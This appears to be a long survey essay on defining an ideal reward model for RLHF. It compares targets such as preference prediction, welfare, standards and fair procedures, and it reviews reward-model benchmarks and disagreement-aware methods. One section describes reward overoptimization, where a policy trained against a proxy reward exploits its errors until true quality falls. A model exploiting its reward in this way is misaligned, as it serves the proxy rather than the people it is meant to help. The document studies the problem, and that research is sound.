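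A defender can point out that laws have the same problem. Courts settle unclear cases one at a time, and a law's meaning becomes more definite as decisions accumulate. A developer could similarly publish difficult cases with explanations and train the judge on them. A published standard also gives outsiders something to criticise, unlike a set of unexplained comparisons.

That benefit depends on whether outsiders can check that the company follows its own standard. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, points out that industrial RLHF is too closed for outsiders to tell whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received. Outsiders can read the Model Spec and observe how a model behaves, but the steps between the two are largely unaudited.

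A reward model could also follow a bad standard perfectly. If a company's constitution required its college chatbot to leave out financial aid to save space, a reward model that penalised the Pell Grant reply would make no error by this definition. We need some other reason to accept the standard, and one possible reason is that people chose it fairly.

### Scores from a fair procedure

Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different values could accept as fair, not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He doubts that any current theory is wholly true, since each of the main Western candidates either has strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much open. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't rely on evidence and argument to convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building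 one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

By the procedural definition, a reward model is ideal if its scores match the ranking, or follow the principles, that a fair procedure produces. Gabriel considers several procedures, and they can lead to different results.

People can look for an overlapping consensus, John Rawls's term for agreement on principles among people who have different reasons for accepting them. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think human life is sacred and others because they see these rights as a contract between citizens and the state. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open. Developers would get more guidance from rights to receive goods and services, but those have less support. Such a consensus would forbid an assistant to help with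 torture, but it might not require a college chatbot to mention financial aid.

People could instead ask what they would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they know neither their position in society nor their moral beliefs. This is Rawls's counterpart to Harsanyi's thought experiment. As before, it favours mentioning the Pell Grant, and someone who might be about to open a café would presumably want to hear about the rent. Someone who didn't know whether they opposed assisted dying might reject both replies in favour of one that explains the arguments. Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil would probably want safe AI, and more tentatively that they would favour human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. He also expects them to choose different principles for different kinds of AI.

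In a vote, unlike in a thought experiment, people actually endorse the result. Gabriel suggests that this endorsement can give principles legitimacy, which matters more as AI systems start to make decisions on a national or international scale.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a form of contractualism, in which the people with a stake in an AI system negotiate its standards. The more demanding version requires that developers be able to justify the standards to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. If most users said they would enjoy a language model that could produce copyrighted short stories, majority rule would allow it, but a contractualist might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, when annotators disagree about whether a text is harmful, a developer could give more weight to those it might harm, who also often know more about its effects.

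They also warn against confusing an aggregation rule with the goal it serves. A developer might use a majority vote because it usually identifies harmful text correctly, and would then have reason to overrule the majority when it is wrong about a text. If the developer instead uses the vote because they think the majority has a right to decide, overruling it would be a mistake.

### Whom to ask, and how to combine the answers

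Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholder population, everyone the AI system will affect. Developers usually can't ask all of these people, so they need a smaller group to speak for the rest. They could draw a sample with the right share of each group, convene a citizens' assembly, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need somebody to represent them. In practice, developers have mostly recruited annotators through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

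The paper also proposes making the aggregation rule an explicit step in training. In one version, several people rank the replies to each prompt, a chosen voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply. The developer then applies it to a sample of N profiles that represents the stakeholders, and calculates

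score of A = W(predicted rating of A by person 1, …, predicted rating of A by person N)

where W is a rule such as the average or the median. The choice of W affects how much people can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three evaluators honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the evaluator who gave the 3 changes it to 0, the average drops from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

The voting rule can decide the result even when everyone votes honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The voters could be an assembly choosing how an assistant should respond to questions about assisted dying. The assistant can explain both sides without a verdict (A), give a verdict if the user wants one (B), or decline and suggest someone to talk to (C).

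| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Under Borda's method, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B 12–11. The majorities form a cycle, since B beats C 13–10 and C beats A 15–8. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Each option wins under one reasonable rule, so the assembly would have to agree on a rule before it could settle on an answer.

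Some developers have begun to ask the public about the standards they set for their models. Conitzer and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, as a case where people chose the principles collectively. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed people about its Model Spec. Asking people about principles is more practical than asking them about every reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it also makes public deliberation more accessible, because people can discuss how a system should behave without negotiating every detail of its training.

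But people who agree on principles may not agree on particular replies. Suppose 95% of the people in a survey endorse both "be accurate" and "be encouraging". The same people could still split 70–30 over which reply to the café plan is better. If the developer also asked them to compare replies, it would find the split and then need a rule for resolving it. The developer also decides which results to adopt, unless it has committed in advance to following them.

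### Who counts as the public?

Every procedure requires a choice of participants, and that choice can determine the verdict, as the choice of population did for the prediction target. If the college chatbot's developer consulted everyone who might apply to college, not only its existing customers, low-income students could have a much larger share of the vote. A national assembly and a global one might reach opposite conclusions on assisted dying.

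The participants can't settle this by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. One option is to include everyone affected, but people are affected to different degrees. Giving more weight to those with more at stake requires comparing what different people have to lose, which is the same difficulty that arose for the welfare target.

Gabriel's account of existing AI principles shows how narrow participation can be in practice. Companies and private industry produced the largest share of the documents in Jobin's review, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that a global consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, because legitimate principles require recognising people's right to influence them and because nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

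People may also fail to agree at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it seems. Developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and each group could run its own system if it has little effect on outsiders. They hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards for systems that could seriously harm others. They add that agreeing on some norms is easier than agreeing on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences, which seems right. But hypothetical agreement lacks the actual endorsement that made voting attractive, and someone still has to work out what people would agree to.

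### Fair procedures with bad results

A fair and inclusive assembly could approve an assistant that treats a minority badly, just as a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. The verdict may give the state the authority to act, but it doesn't make the defendant guilty. Gabriel notes that many societies have accepted serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality because we may be making similar mistakes.

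One way to guard against a procedure going wrong is to limit what it can approve, for instance by protecting certain rights. This seems sensible, but the procedure then no longer fully defines the ideal reward model. If another procedure chose the limits, that procedure could also go wrong. If something else justifies them, a reply can be bad even though a fair procedure endorsed it. A developer can also repeat the consultation every few years, which would help people correct errors they have noticed but not errors they all still share.

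A supporter of fair procedures can accept all this and reply that any target can be mistaken. When a company imposes its own standard, the people affected by its mistakes had no part in making them. A procedure at least gives them a way to object, which is a good reason to use one even if it doesn't make the results correct.

### Judging the reward model by its policy

People interact with the policy rather than the reward model's scores, so a developer could define a good reward model as one that produces a good policy. Lambert and colleagues describe this as current practice, in which "the reward model is deemed good when it is good for the downstream task".

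To state this target exactly, we need a starting model, a training method, and a measure V of how good a policy is. A reward model is ideal if training on its scores gives the policy with the highest V. The scores don't have to predict anyone's choices or measure how good a reply is.

The assisted-dying case shows why this can be an improvement. Under the prediction target, the two replies tie, so a starting model that condemns assisted dying nine times out of ten keeps its lean. If the developer wants the policy to write each reply half the time, and β is 0.1, the scores have to satisfy

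r_permissible − r_wrong = 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 0.22

So the ideal reward model scores the reply that calls assisted dying permissible 0.22 higher, even though the annotators don't favour it overall. If the starting model had leaned equally far the other way, the ideal gap would be −0.22 for the same annotators with the same opinions. The ideal scores depend on the starting model because they are used to change that particular model.

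This view also explains why accurate predictions may not be enough. Lambert, who calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", compares RLHF with a branch of robotics and control in which engineers train a model to predict how a system will behave and then use it to choose actions. A model with better overall predictions can lead to worse control, since its remaining errors may occur where they matter most. In RLHF, developers train the reward model to predict choices, but they want a good policy.

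However, the developer still has to define V. If V is how often users prefer the policy's replies, we are back to predicting preferences, and the objections to counting choices apply again. If V is how well students and café owners do afterwards, we are back to welfare. A developer could also measure compliance with a constitution, which raises the problems of standards, or let an assembly judge the policy, which raises the problems of procedures. A company could also define V as revenue, though few people would defend that as an account of what makes a reply good.

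Tying the ideal scores to one policy also makes them harder to inspect and reuse. An auditor who saw the 0.22 gap might conclude that the developer favoured assisted dying, when the developer was correcting a bias against it. If the developer later used the same reward model with a neutral starting model, the policy would call assisted dying permissible nine times out of ten. Lambert and colleagues point out that companies may reuse a private reward model to train their next model. They recommend specifying what a reward model should and shouldn't encode, even if this reduces short-term performance, because doing so would let more people take part and could reduce harm.

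### The six targets compared

The table applies all six definitions to the test cases. The standard is the role of a good assistant, as described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

| Target | Pell Grant | Assisted dying | Café plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted choices | Leave it out | Tie | Praise |
| Welfare | Include it | Depends on what each side has at stake | Warning, if the user will really open the café |
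| Informed preferences | Leave it out on a head count, include it if people's informed selves care about other students | Unknown, since informed people may still disagree | Warning |
| Standard | Include it | Tie, because both replies take a side | Warning |
| Fair procedure | Depends on who takes part and by what rule | Depends on who takes part and by what rule | Probably the warning |
| Good policy | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure and the starting model | Depends on the measure |
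| Where they agree | Welfare and the standard favour including it | Predicted choices and the standard give a tie, for different reasons | Four of the six favour the warning |

The targets agree most on the café plan, where most people who prefer the praise have missed a fact. Someone who cares about welfare and someone who cares about honest advice can both support the warning without settling their differences. On the Pell Grant case, the targets split mainly by whether they consider how much each person has at stake. On assisted dying, no target clearly favours either reply, and the two that give a tie would disagree with each other if public opinion shifted to 60–40.

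### Is there one right target?

A moral realist thinks that some replies are better than others regardless of what anyone believes. If so, the only right target is the truth about which reply is better, and the six definitions are at most ways of estimating it. Realism easily explains how a whole society can be wrong. But it doesn't give developers a way to find the truth, and people who are confident they have found it may feel entitled to ignore everyone else.

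Gabriel thinks the dispute over realism matters less here than we might expect, because developers can only align AI with people's beliefs about value, not with value itself. Those beliefs might be worth following because they track moral facts, or because shared values help communities cooperate. This is persuasive about training data. But realism can still affect what a developer does when nearly everyone agrees, since a realist has reason to keep looking for evidence that the consensus is wrong.

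Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure, such as a choice behind the veil of ignorance. On this view, no moral truth exists independently of the procedure, so its results cannot be wrong. This gives people a reason to accept a result they dislike, provided the procedure treated them fairly. But constructivists must explain what makes a procedure suitable. If it is suitable because it tends to give good results, something other than the procedure must make them good. Constructivists can answer instead that the procedure expresses respect for people as equals. But then the value of equal respect must come from something other than a procedure, or from another procedure that needs its own defence.

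A pluralist thinks that different prompts call for different targets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that different AI systems should follow norms suited to their use. They also accept that a single score can work well in narrow tasks such as grocery shopping or homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. A developer could apply the same idea within one reward model, which would predict people's choices between goldfish poems, favour accuracy about the café, and follow a rule on assisted dying set by a public procedure.

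This doesn't make the scores inconsistent, because scores for different prompts don't need to be comparable. Pluralism also fits the table well, since no single definition is convincing in all three cases.

A pluralist still needs a rule for deciding which target applies to which prompt, and people can disagree about that rule too. A company could call the Pell Grant paragraph a matter of taste and let its customers outvote the students who need it. Some prompts also belong to several categories, such as a request for a funny poem about assisted dying. Still, people may find it easier to agree that a café budget should include the rent, or that a goldfish poem is a matter of taste, than to agree on a general theory of what makes a reply good.

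## What benchmarks count as good reward model behaviour

Every benchmark for reward models assumes a target, because its builders must decide which replies are better before they can mark a reward model wrong. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used one, mostly assumes that scores should follow correctness. When one answer is worse than another for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement, the researchers expect a good reward model to choose the better one "100% of the time".

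### Items with a correct answer

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected reply, and a reward model gets a point when it scores the chosen one higher. Some items pair a working program with a buggy version that may differ by only a word or two. Others pair a reply from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model, or a reply to the prompt with a well-written reply to a slightly different prompt. In the safety items, a refusal is chosen over dangerous text, but an answer is chosen over a refusal when a harmless prompt contains alarming words.

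The benchmark also includes older test sets of human choices, where the goal is instead to predict what people choose. The leading reward models in the 2024 paper got more than 96% of the ordinary chat items right but only about 75% of the items in these older sets. Lambert and colleagues gave the older sets half the weight of every other section, partly because the data are noisy, so they make up a ninth of the final score.

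*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark of the same name. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct reply and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the correct answer | Top model's score |
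|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that checks whether the reply obeys | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The most common answer among several models, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Rejected replies answer an altered prompt | 98.4 |
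| Ties | 102 | Right and wrong answers that the researchers compiled with AI help | 81.2 |

That model averaged 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5 for Claude Opus 4, both general-purpose language models acting as judges. These figures date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about the best AI judges of late 2026. The factuality labels also count a mistake as true if GPT-4o and Claude both make it.

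The Ties domain covers questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers has to be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. A model that gives red 3.0, violet 2.2 and brown 1.0 passes both checks, because red and violet are 0.8 apart and brown is 1.2 below violet. If it gave red 9.0 instead, the order would still be right, but training would do more to make a policy always answer red than to stop it answering brown.

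The answers in this test are equally correct, but people may still agree on which one they prefer. If everybody preferred "blue", a reward model that predicted their choices would correctly score it much higher.

### Contested questions the benchmarks leave out

Malik and colleagues adapted their safety items from an existing list of requests that an assistant might decline. They dropped four categories because people still debate how a model should respond to them: subjective matters, underspecified requests, requests that treat the assistant as human, and requests for formats a model can't handle. They also avoided conflicts between following instructions and writing a good reply. All four replies to each instruction item come from the same language model, since it wasn't clear whether a poor reply that obeys an instruction is better than a good one that doesn't. They removed the strictest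 instructions, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them ruined the replies.

Malik and colleagues say that using ground-truth answers avoids biasing the benchmark towards certain groups' preferences. This does avoid rewarding such a bias, but it also means the benchmark can't detect one. A reward model that always favoured the reply condemning assisted dying could get the same score as one that always favoured the opposite reply. The benchmark also can't test the Pell Grant case, because both replies could be accurate, safe and on topic.

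Some of the remaining items are open to dispute. In one, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark counts a refusal as correct because of the risk of infection. Some people would rather the assistant explained how to do it hygienically. The final score also depends on how the domains are weighted. It is a plain average of the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

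### The ceiling on accuracy

When a benchmark uses people's choices as its answers, even an ideal reward model can't get them all right. Suppose 90%, 70%, 55% and 50% of people prefer the first reply in four pairs, and one person drawn at random labels each pair. A fixed ranking does best by putting the first reply ahead every time, and on average it then matches

(90% + 70% + 55% + 50%) / 4 = 66.25%

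of the labels. Putting the second reply ahead would lower the figure for any of the first three pairs and make no difference to the fourth. Two people drawn at random would agree with each other only about 60% of the time. A reward model could therefore seem to judge better than people do when it has only learned what most of them choose.

Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older preference test sets at between 60 and 70%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a later benchmark that includes votes from Chatbot Arena, and results on it look consistent with a similar limit. Malik and colleagues tested 14 reasonably good reward models of their own on these votes. All scored between 59.5 and 63.5%, although their RewardBench scores ranged from 76 to 89%.

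A developer could raise the maximum score to 100% by labelling each pair with the majority's choice and dropping exact ties, but this would hide disagreement in the benchmark, as it does in training data.

### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher score. Calibration also concerns the size of the gap: the predicted probabilities should match how often people choose each reply, so the gap should be small where people are split. Three imaginary reward models show the difference on the same four pairs:

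| Reward model | Gap at 90–10 | Gap at 70–30 | Gap at 55–45 | Gap at 50–50 | Best possible accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on each pair | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0 | 66.25% | 0.58 |
| Same moderate gap | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 66.25% | 0.64 |
| Same large gap | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 66.25% | 1.06 |

The model with the moderate gap predicts about 66% for every pair, which matches the overall share of people who choose the first reply. It would therefore look calibrated in a check that pooled all four pairs. A developer needs several labels per pair to see that the model misjudges each one.

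These differences affect the policy. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the exact solution leaves the odds on the evenly split pair unchanged if the reward gap is 0, but multiplies them by about ten trillion if the gap is 3.

### Do reward models notice disagreement?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models score two replies closer together when annotators disagree about which is better. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose makers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs met this definition,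 compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

Three of the researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting, unclear prompts and taste were also common, while factual or other errors contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. These percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the replies, but they are evidence against attributing most disagreement to carelessness.

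Next, they trained reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings, combined across annotators. The average gap between its scores for the two replies was 1.57 where annotators agreed on the better reply and 0.86 where most of them called a tie. It was 1.22 where they disagreed and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. The gap for the most divisive pairs was therefore closer to that for agreed preferences than to that for ties.

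Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify the pairs with strong disagreement by looking for small gaps. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Two of these were large public models, so the failure wasn't limited to the small models the researchers had trained.

On MultiPref, training on every annotator's label made the Bradley–Terry model less confident overall but no better at detecting disagreement. Its average confidence fell from 79% to 67% on agreed preferences and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. In principle, a model trained with the standard loss can learn an even split from individual labels, but it also has to predict from the text alone which new pairs people will disagree on. About 10,000 training pairs may be too few for that.

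Language models acting as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of pairs where they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether the assistant should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the reply that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. An assistant would therefore score lower if its developer trained it to refuse whenever some users think it should.

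Later results on equally correct answers are encouraging. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and the best ones scored 62.4 on Ties when trained on one preference dataset, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both. This suggests that training data can greatly improve the size of the gaps. However, knowing that red and violet are both colours of the rainbow is much easier than knowing which replies divide people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which asks AI judges to pick the best of four replies, excludes all 102 Ties prompts because they don't fit that format.

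### Following preferences stated in the prompt

People who disagree about length or tone can often just tell the assistant what they want. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models account for such requests. The benchmark has 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models write four replies to the same request that differ clearly in how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured they are. Each reply then gets its own tailored prompt, which it suits better than the other three do, and two paraphrases of that prompt. In an item about armed robbery, a terse, formal reply goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request for a talk to teenagers.

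Each of the four replies is correct for a quarter of an item's prompts, so a reward model that ranked the replies the same way whatever the prompt would score exactly 25% at choosing the best reply and 50% at comparing pairs. The highest scores among the 24 models were about 49% and 70%. Reward models evidently respond to stated preferences, but they often fail to rank the right reply first. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model that scored 70% on pairs, averaged 78.4 on RewardBench 2.

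Some of the errors may come from the benchmark rather than the reward models. Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality checks, while people inspected a random 20% of the items. If human readers would sometimes choose a different reply from the one marked correct, a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would score below 100%.

Zhou and Li also measure how often a reward model ranks the four replies in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. This measure needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that ignored the prompt would score perfectly on it.

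RMGAP assumes that the right reply is the one the user asked for. This works well for style, and the benchmark excludes harmful requests and refusals. But if the café owner wrote, "Tell me only what you like about my plan," the assumption would favour the praise, while a standard that requires accurate advice would favour mentioning the rent.

### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy

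A reward model that predicts people's choices better does not always produce a better policy. Lambert and Calandra call this problem objective mismatch in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023).

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can score high on a benchmark yet do little to improve a policy trained with it. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from a fixed language model. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores picked better replies (correlation 0.87). In a second experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 each raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. The three with the highest benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

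Those three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from a different family, Tulu. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same line of models as the policy. Accuracy still matters among the lowest-scoring reward models, since one that scored 6 on the benchmark reduced the policy's average to 38. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies.

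One reason for the mismatch is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of replies, while training moves the policy towards new ones, including some that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by letting a "gold" reward model play the part of the human annotators. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, even though the policy was still being rewarded for moving in the same direction. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

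gold score = d × (α − β_g × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β_g are constants fitted to the results (β_g is not the drift penalty). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β_g − 1). With α = 1 and β_g = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 and is back at its starting level by about 55. After that, the policy is worse than if nobody had trained it.

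Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline in performance. Researchers know less about how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law for it. The gold model also represents only one fixed set of preferences, so these experiments don't show what happens when the people it stands for disagree.

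A reward model can also rank every reply correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the replies a policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit that grows as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

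Suppose a policy writes reply A half the time and reply B almost all the rest of the time, and A is better. One reward model ranks all possible replies correctly but scores A only 0.01 above B, because it uses most of its range on replies the policy almost never writes. Another scores A one point above B but ranks the rare replies wrongly. The variance of the reward over the policy's replies is about 0.000025 for the first model and 0.25 for the second, so the lower limit on training time is about 21 times higher for the accurate model. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with a very inaccurate one by any factor. Since the variance depends on what the policy tends to write, training speed with the same reward model can also differ between policies. Their experiments with models of up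 to eight billion parameters supported the theory.

High variance is compatible with calibration, which requires small gaps where people are split, because the theorem assumes that a true reward exists and that the policy should increase it. If people are evenly split on assisted dying and the developer wants to predict their choices, the policy has nothing to learn from the comparison, and slow training does no harm. Low variance is a problem when one reply really is better by the developer's target but the scores barely differ.

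### Where the targets agree and conflict

Whichever of the six targets a developer chooses, a reward model should give stable scores when somebody rewords a prompt or reply without changing its meaning or tone. The missing rent matters just as much whether a café owner asks "Is this plan sound?" or "Would this plan work?" None of the targets gives a reason to favour text from a particular language model either. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank replies from their own base model's family higher than other reward models do.

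Rewarding length for its own sake is also hard to defend. More detail can make a reply better, but padding should not raise its score. Lambert and colleagues therefore designed RewardBench so that the chosen replies are generally no longer than the rejected ones. However, a reward model meant to predict people's choices accurately has to reward padding if people prefer it. A developer who wants such a model could ask annotators to ignore length, or compare only replies of similar length.

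Every target is compatible with calibration in the broad sense that the gap between two replies' scores should be small when there is little reason to think one is better. But what counts as a reason depends on the target. In the Pell Grant case, predicting choices and maximising welfare require gaps in opposite directions, and correcting a starting model's lean can require a gap even where people are evenly split.

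The conflict is sharper when a benchmark has to mark one reply as correct. If most annotators favour a stereotype, a reward model that predicts their choices should favour it too, yet social-bias tests like those in the 27-model study described earlier would count that as a fault. The same conflict arises with borderline refusals and with flattery that a user has asked for. A benchmark could still include such items if it reported which reply a reward model scores higher, and by how much, without marking either as correct.

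## Reward models that represent disagreement

A reward model that gives each reply one score can rank the two replies about assisted dying or tie them, but the scores don't show that half the public disagrees with each reply. Developers can keep more of the disagreement by predicting a spread of scores, by training a model for each group or person, or by working from pairwise preferences without scores. With any of these methods, somebody still has to decide what the policy should do when people want different things.

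### Distributions of scores over people

One design predicts how people's ratings of a reply would be spread out. In the Pell Grant case, a perfect model of this kind would predict that 80% of students rate the reply without the information 10 and the rest rate it 0. For the reply with the information, it would predict 9 from 80% and 10 from the rest. To train a policy, the developer still has to reduce each distribution to one number, and the verdict depends on how they do it:

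| Summary of the distribution | Without the information | With it | Higher-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 9.2 | With it |
| Median | 10 | 9 | Without it |
| 25th percentile | 10 | 9 | Without it |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 9 | With it |

Scoring replies by a low quantile protects a minority only if it is large enough. Low-income students are 20% of the total, so they affect the 10th percentile but not the 25th. At the 0.01 quantile, which distributional preference learning used to reduce jailbreaks, slightly more than 1% of people could lower a reply's score. Whoever sets the quantile therefore decides what share of people must object to a reply before its score falls.

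Wang and colleagues, who built the diffusion reward model, instead tried subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. This penalises enthusiasm as well as dislike. Suppose everyone rates reply A 5, while 90% of people rate reply B 5 and the other 10% rate it 10. B has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its penalised score is 4.9. This ranks it below A, which scores 5, although nobody likes B less and some people like it much more.

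Wang and colleagues checked their predicted distributions against real disagreement, using HelpSteer2 responses that several annotators had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of these responses, and 24% had both low and high ratings. Turning the model's predicted distribution into the annotators' actual one required moving ratings by 0.80 points on average, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. For correctness ratings, the model also beat this baseline on that measure but did slightly worse on two others.

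The model also predicted separate clusters of ratings for 63% of the responses that polarised annotators, but it did so for 38% of the responses on which their ratings differed by no more than a point. Some of the predicted spread may therefore be the model's uncertainty, and a rule that penalises spread would also penalise responses that people agree about. Some disagreement could also have gone unrecorded, because each response had only a few ratings.

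Even accurate distributions for each reply don't show whether the same people are dissatisfied every time. An assistant could disappoint a different fifth of its users on each question, or the same fifth, such as low-income students, on every question, and the distributions would look the same.

### A reward model for each group

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train a reward model on each group's comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, then trains one policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the goal is

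maximise: the lowest of U_1, U_2, …, U_k

where U_g is the average reward that group g's model gives the policy's responses.

This resembles Rawls's concern for the worst off, but its verdict depends on what the rewards measure. The next table gives the utilities of high-income and low-income students, in that order:

| Measure | Leave the information out | Include it | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
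| Level of utility | 10, 0 | 9, 10 | Include it (9 against 0) |
| Gain over leaving it out | 0, 0 | −1, 10 | Leave it out (0 against −1) |
| Gain over including it | 1, −10 | 0, 0 | Include it (0 against −10) |

(The table assumes that the policy always gives the same reply. Judged by levels, a policy that includes the information 10 times out of 11 does slightly better, since both groups then average 9.09.)

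The max-min rule therefore needs a common zero point, which comparisons can't provide. Adding 100 to every score from one group's model leaves all its predictions unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. Setting each group's zero at the current policy lets any group that would lose from a change block it. If the chatbot already leaves out the Pell Grant, it will continue to leave it out, because high-income students would lose one unit if the chatbot mentioned it.

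Judging by levels avoids this bias towards the current policy, but it can give a lot of power to people who are hard to please. In the earlier example, 1% of users would gain 1,000 units from an assistant that mocks a religious minority. If their utility without the mockery is 0, and everyone else's falls from 10 to 5 with it, the max-min rule chooses mockery because the lowest utility rises from 0 to 5. The rule can treat low-income students and users who enjoy mockery identically, so a developer who wants to help only the students needs some other reason to distinguish them.

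*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) aims instead for a Pareto improvement, meaning that no group does worse than under a baseline model and at least one does better. This requires no common zero, because each group is compared only with its own baseline. However, "better" here means that the reward model predicts the group's choices more accurately, which doesn't measure how much the group benefits from the policy.

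Their method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, which mostly learns the majority's preferences. They then continue training it on each minority's comparisons to produce specialists. Finally, they train a single model with the loss

loss = α × standard loss + (1 − α) × mismatch with the specialist

where the specialist is the one for the annotator's group, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the majority's model gives praise for the café plan an 80% chance of winning and a minority's specialist gives it 20%. The final model learns to predict 80% for a user from the majority and 20% for one from the minority. It receives the user's past choices and a learned code for that user, so it needs no group labels after training.

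Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, both adapted so that some preferences were rare. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, it consists of three preference types, each held by 5% of users. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
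|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Learned code for each user | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
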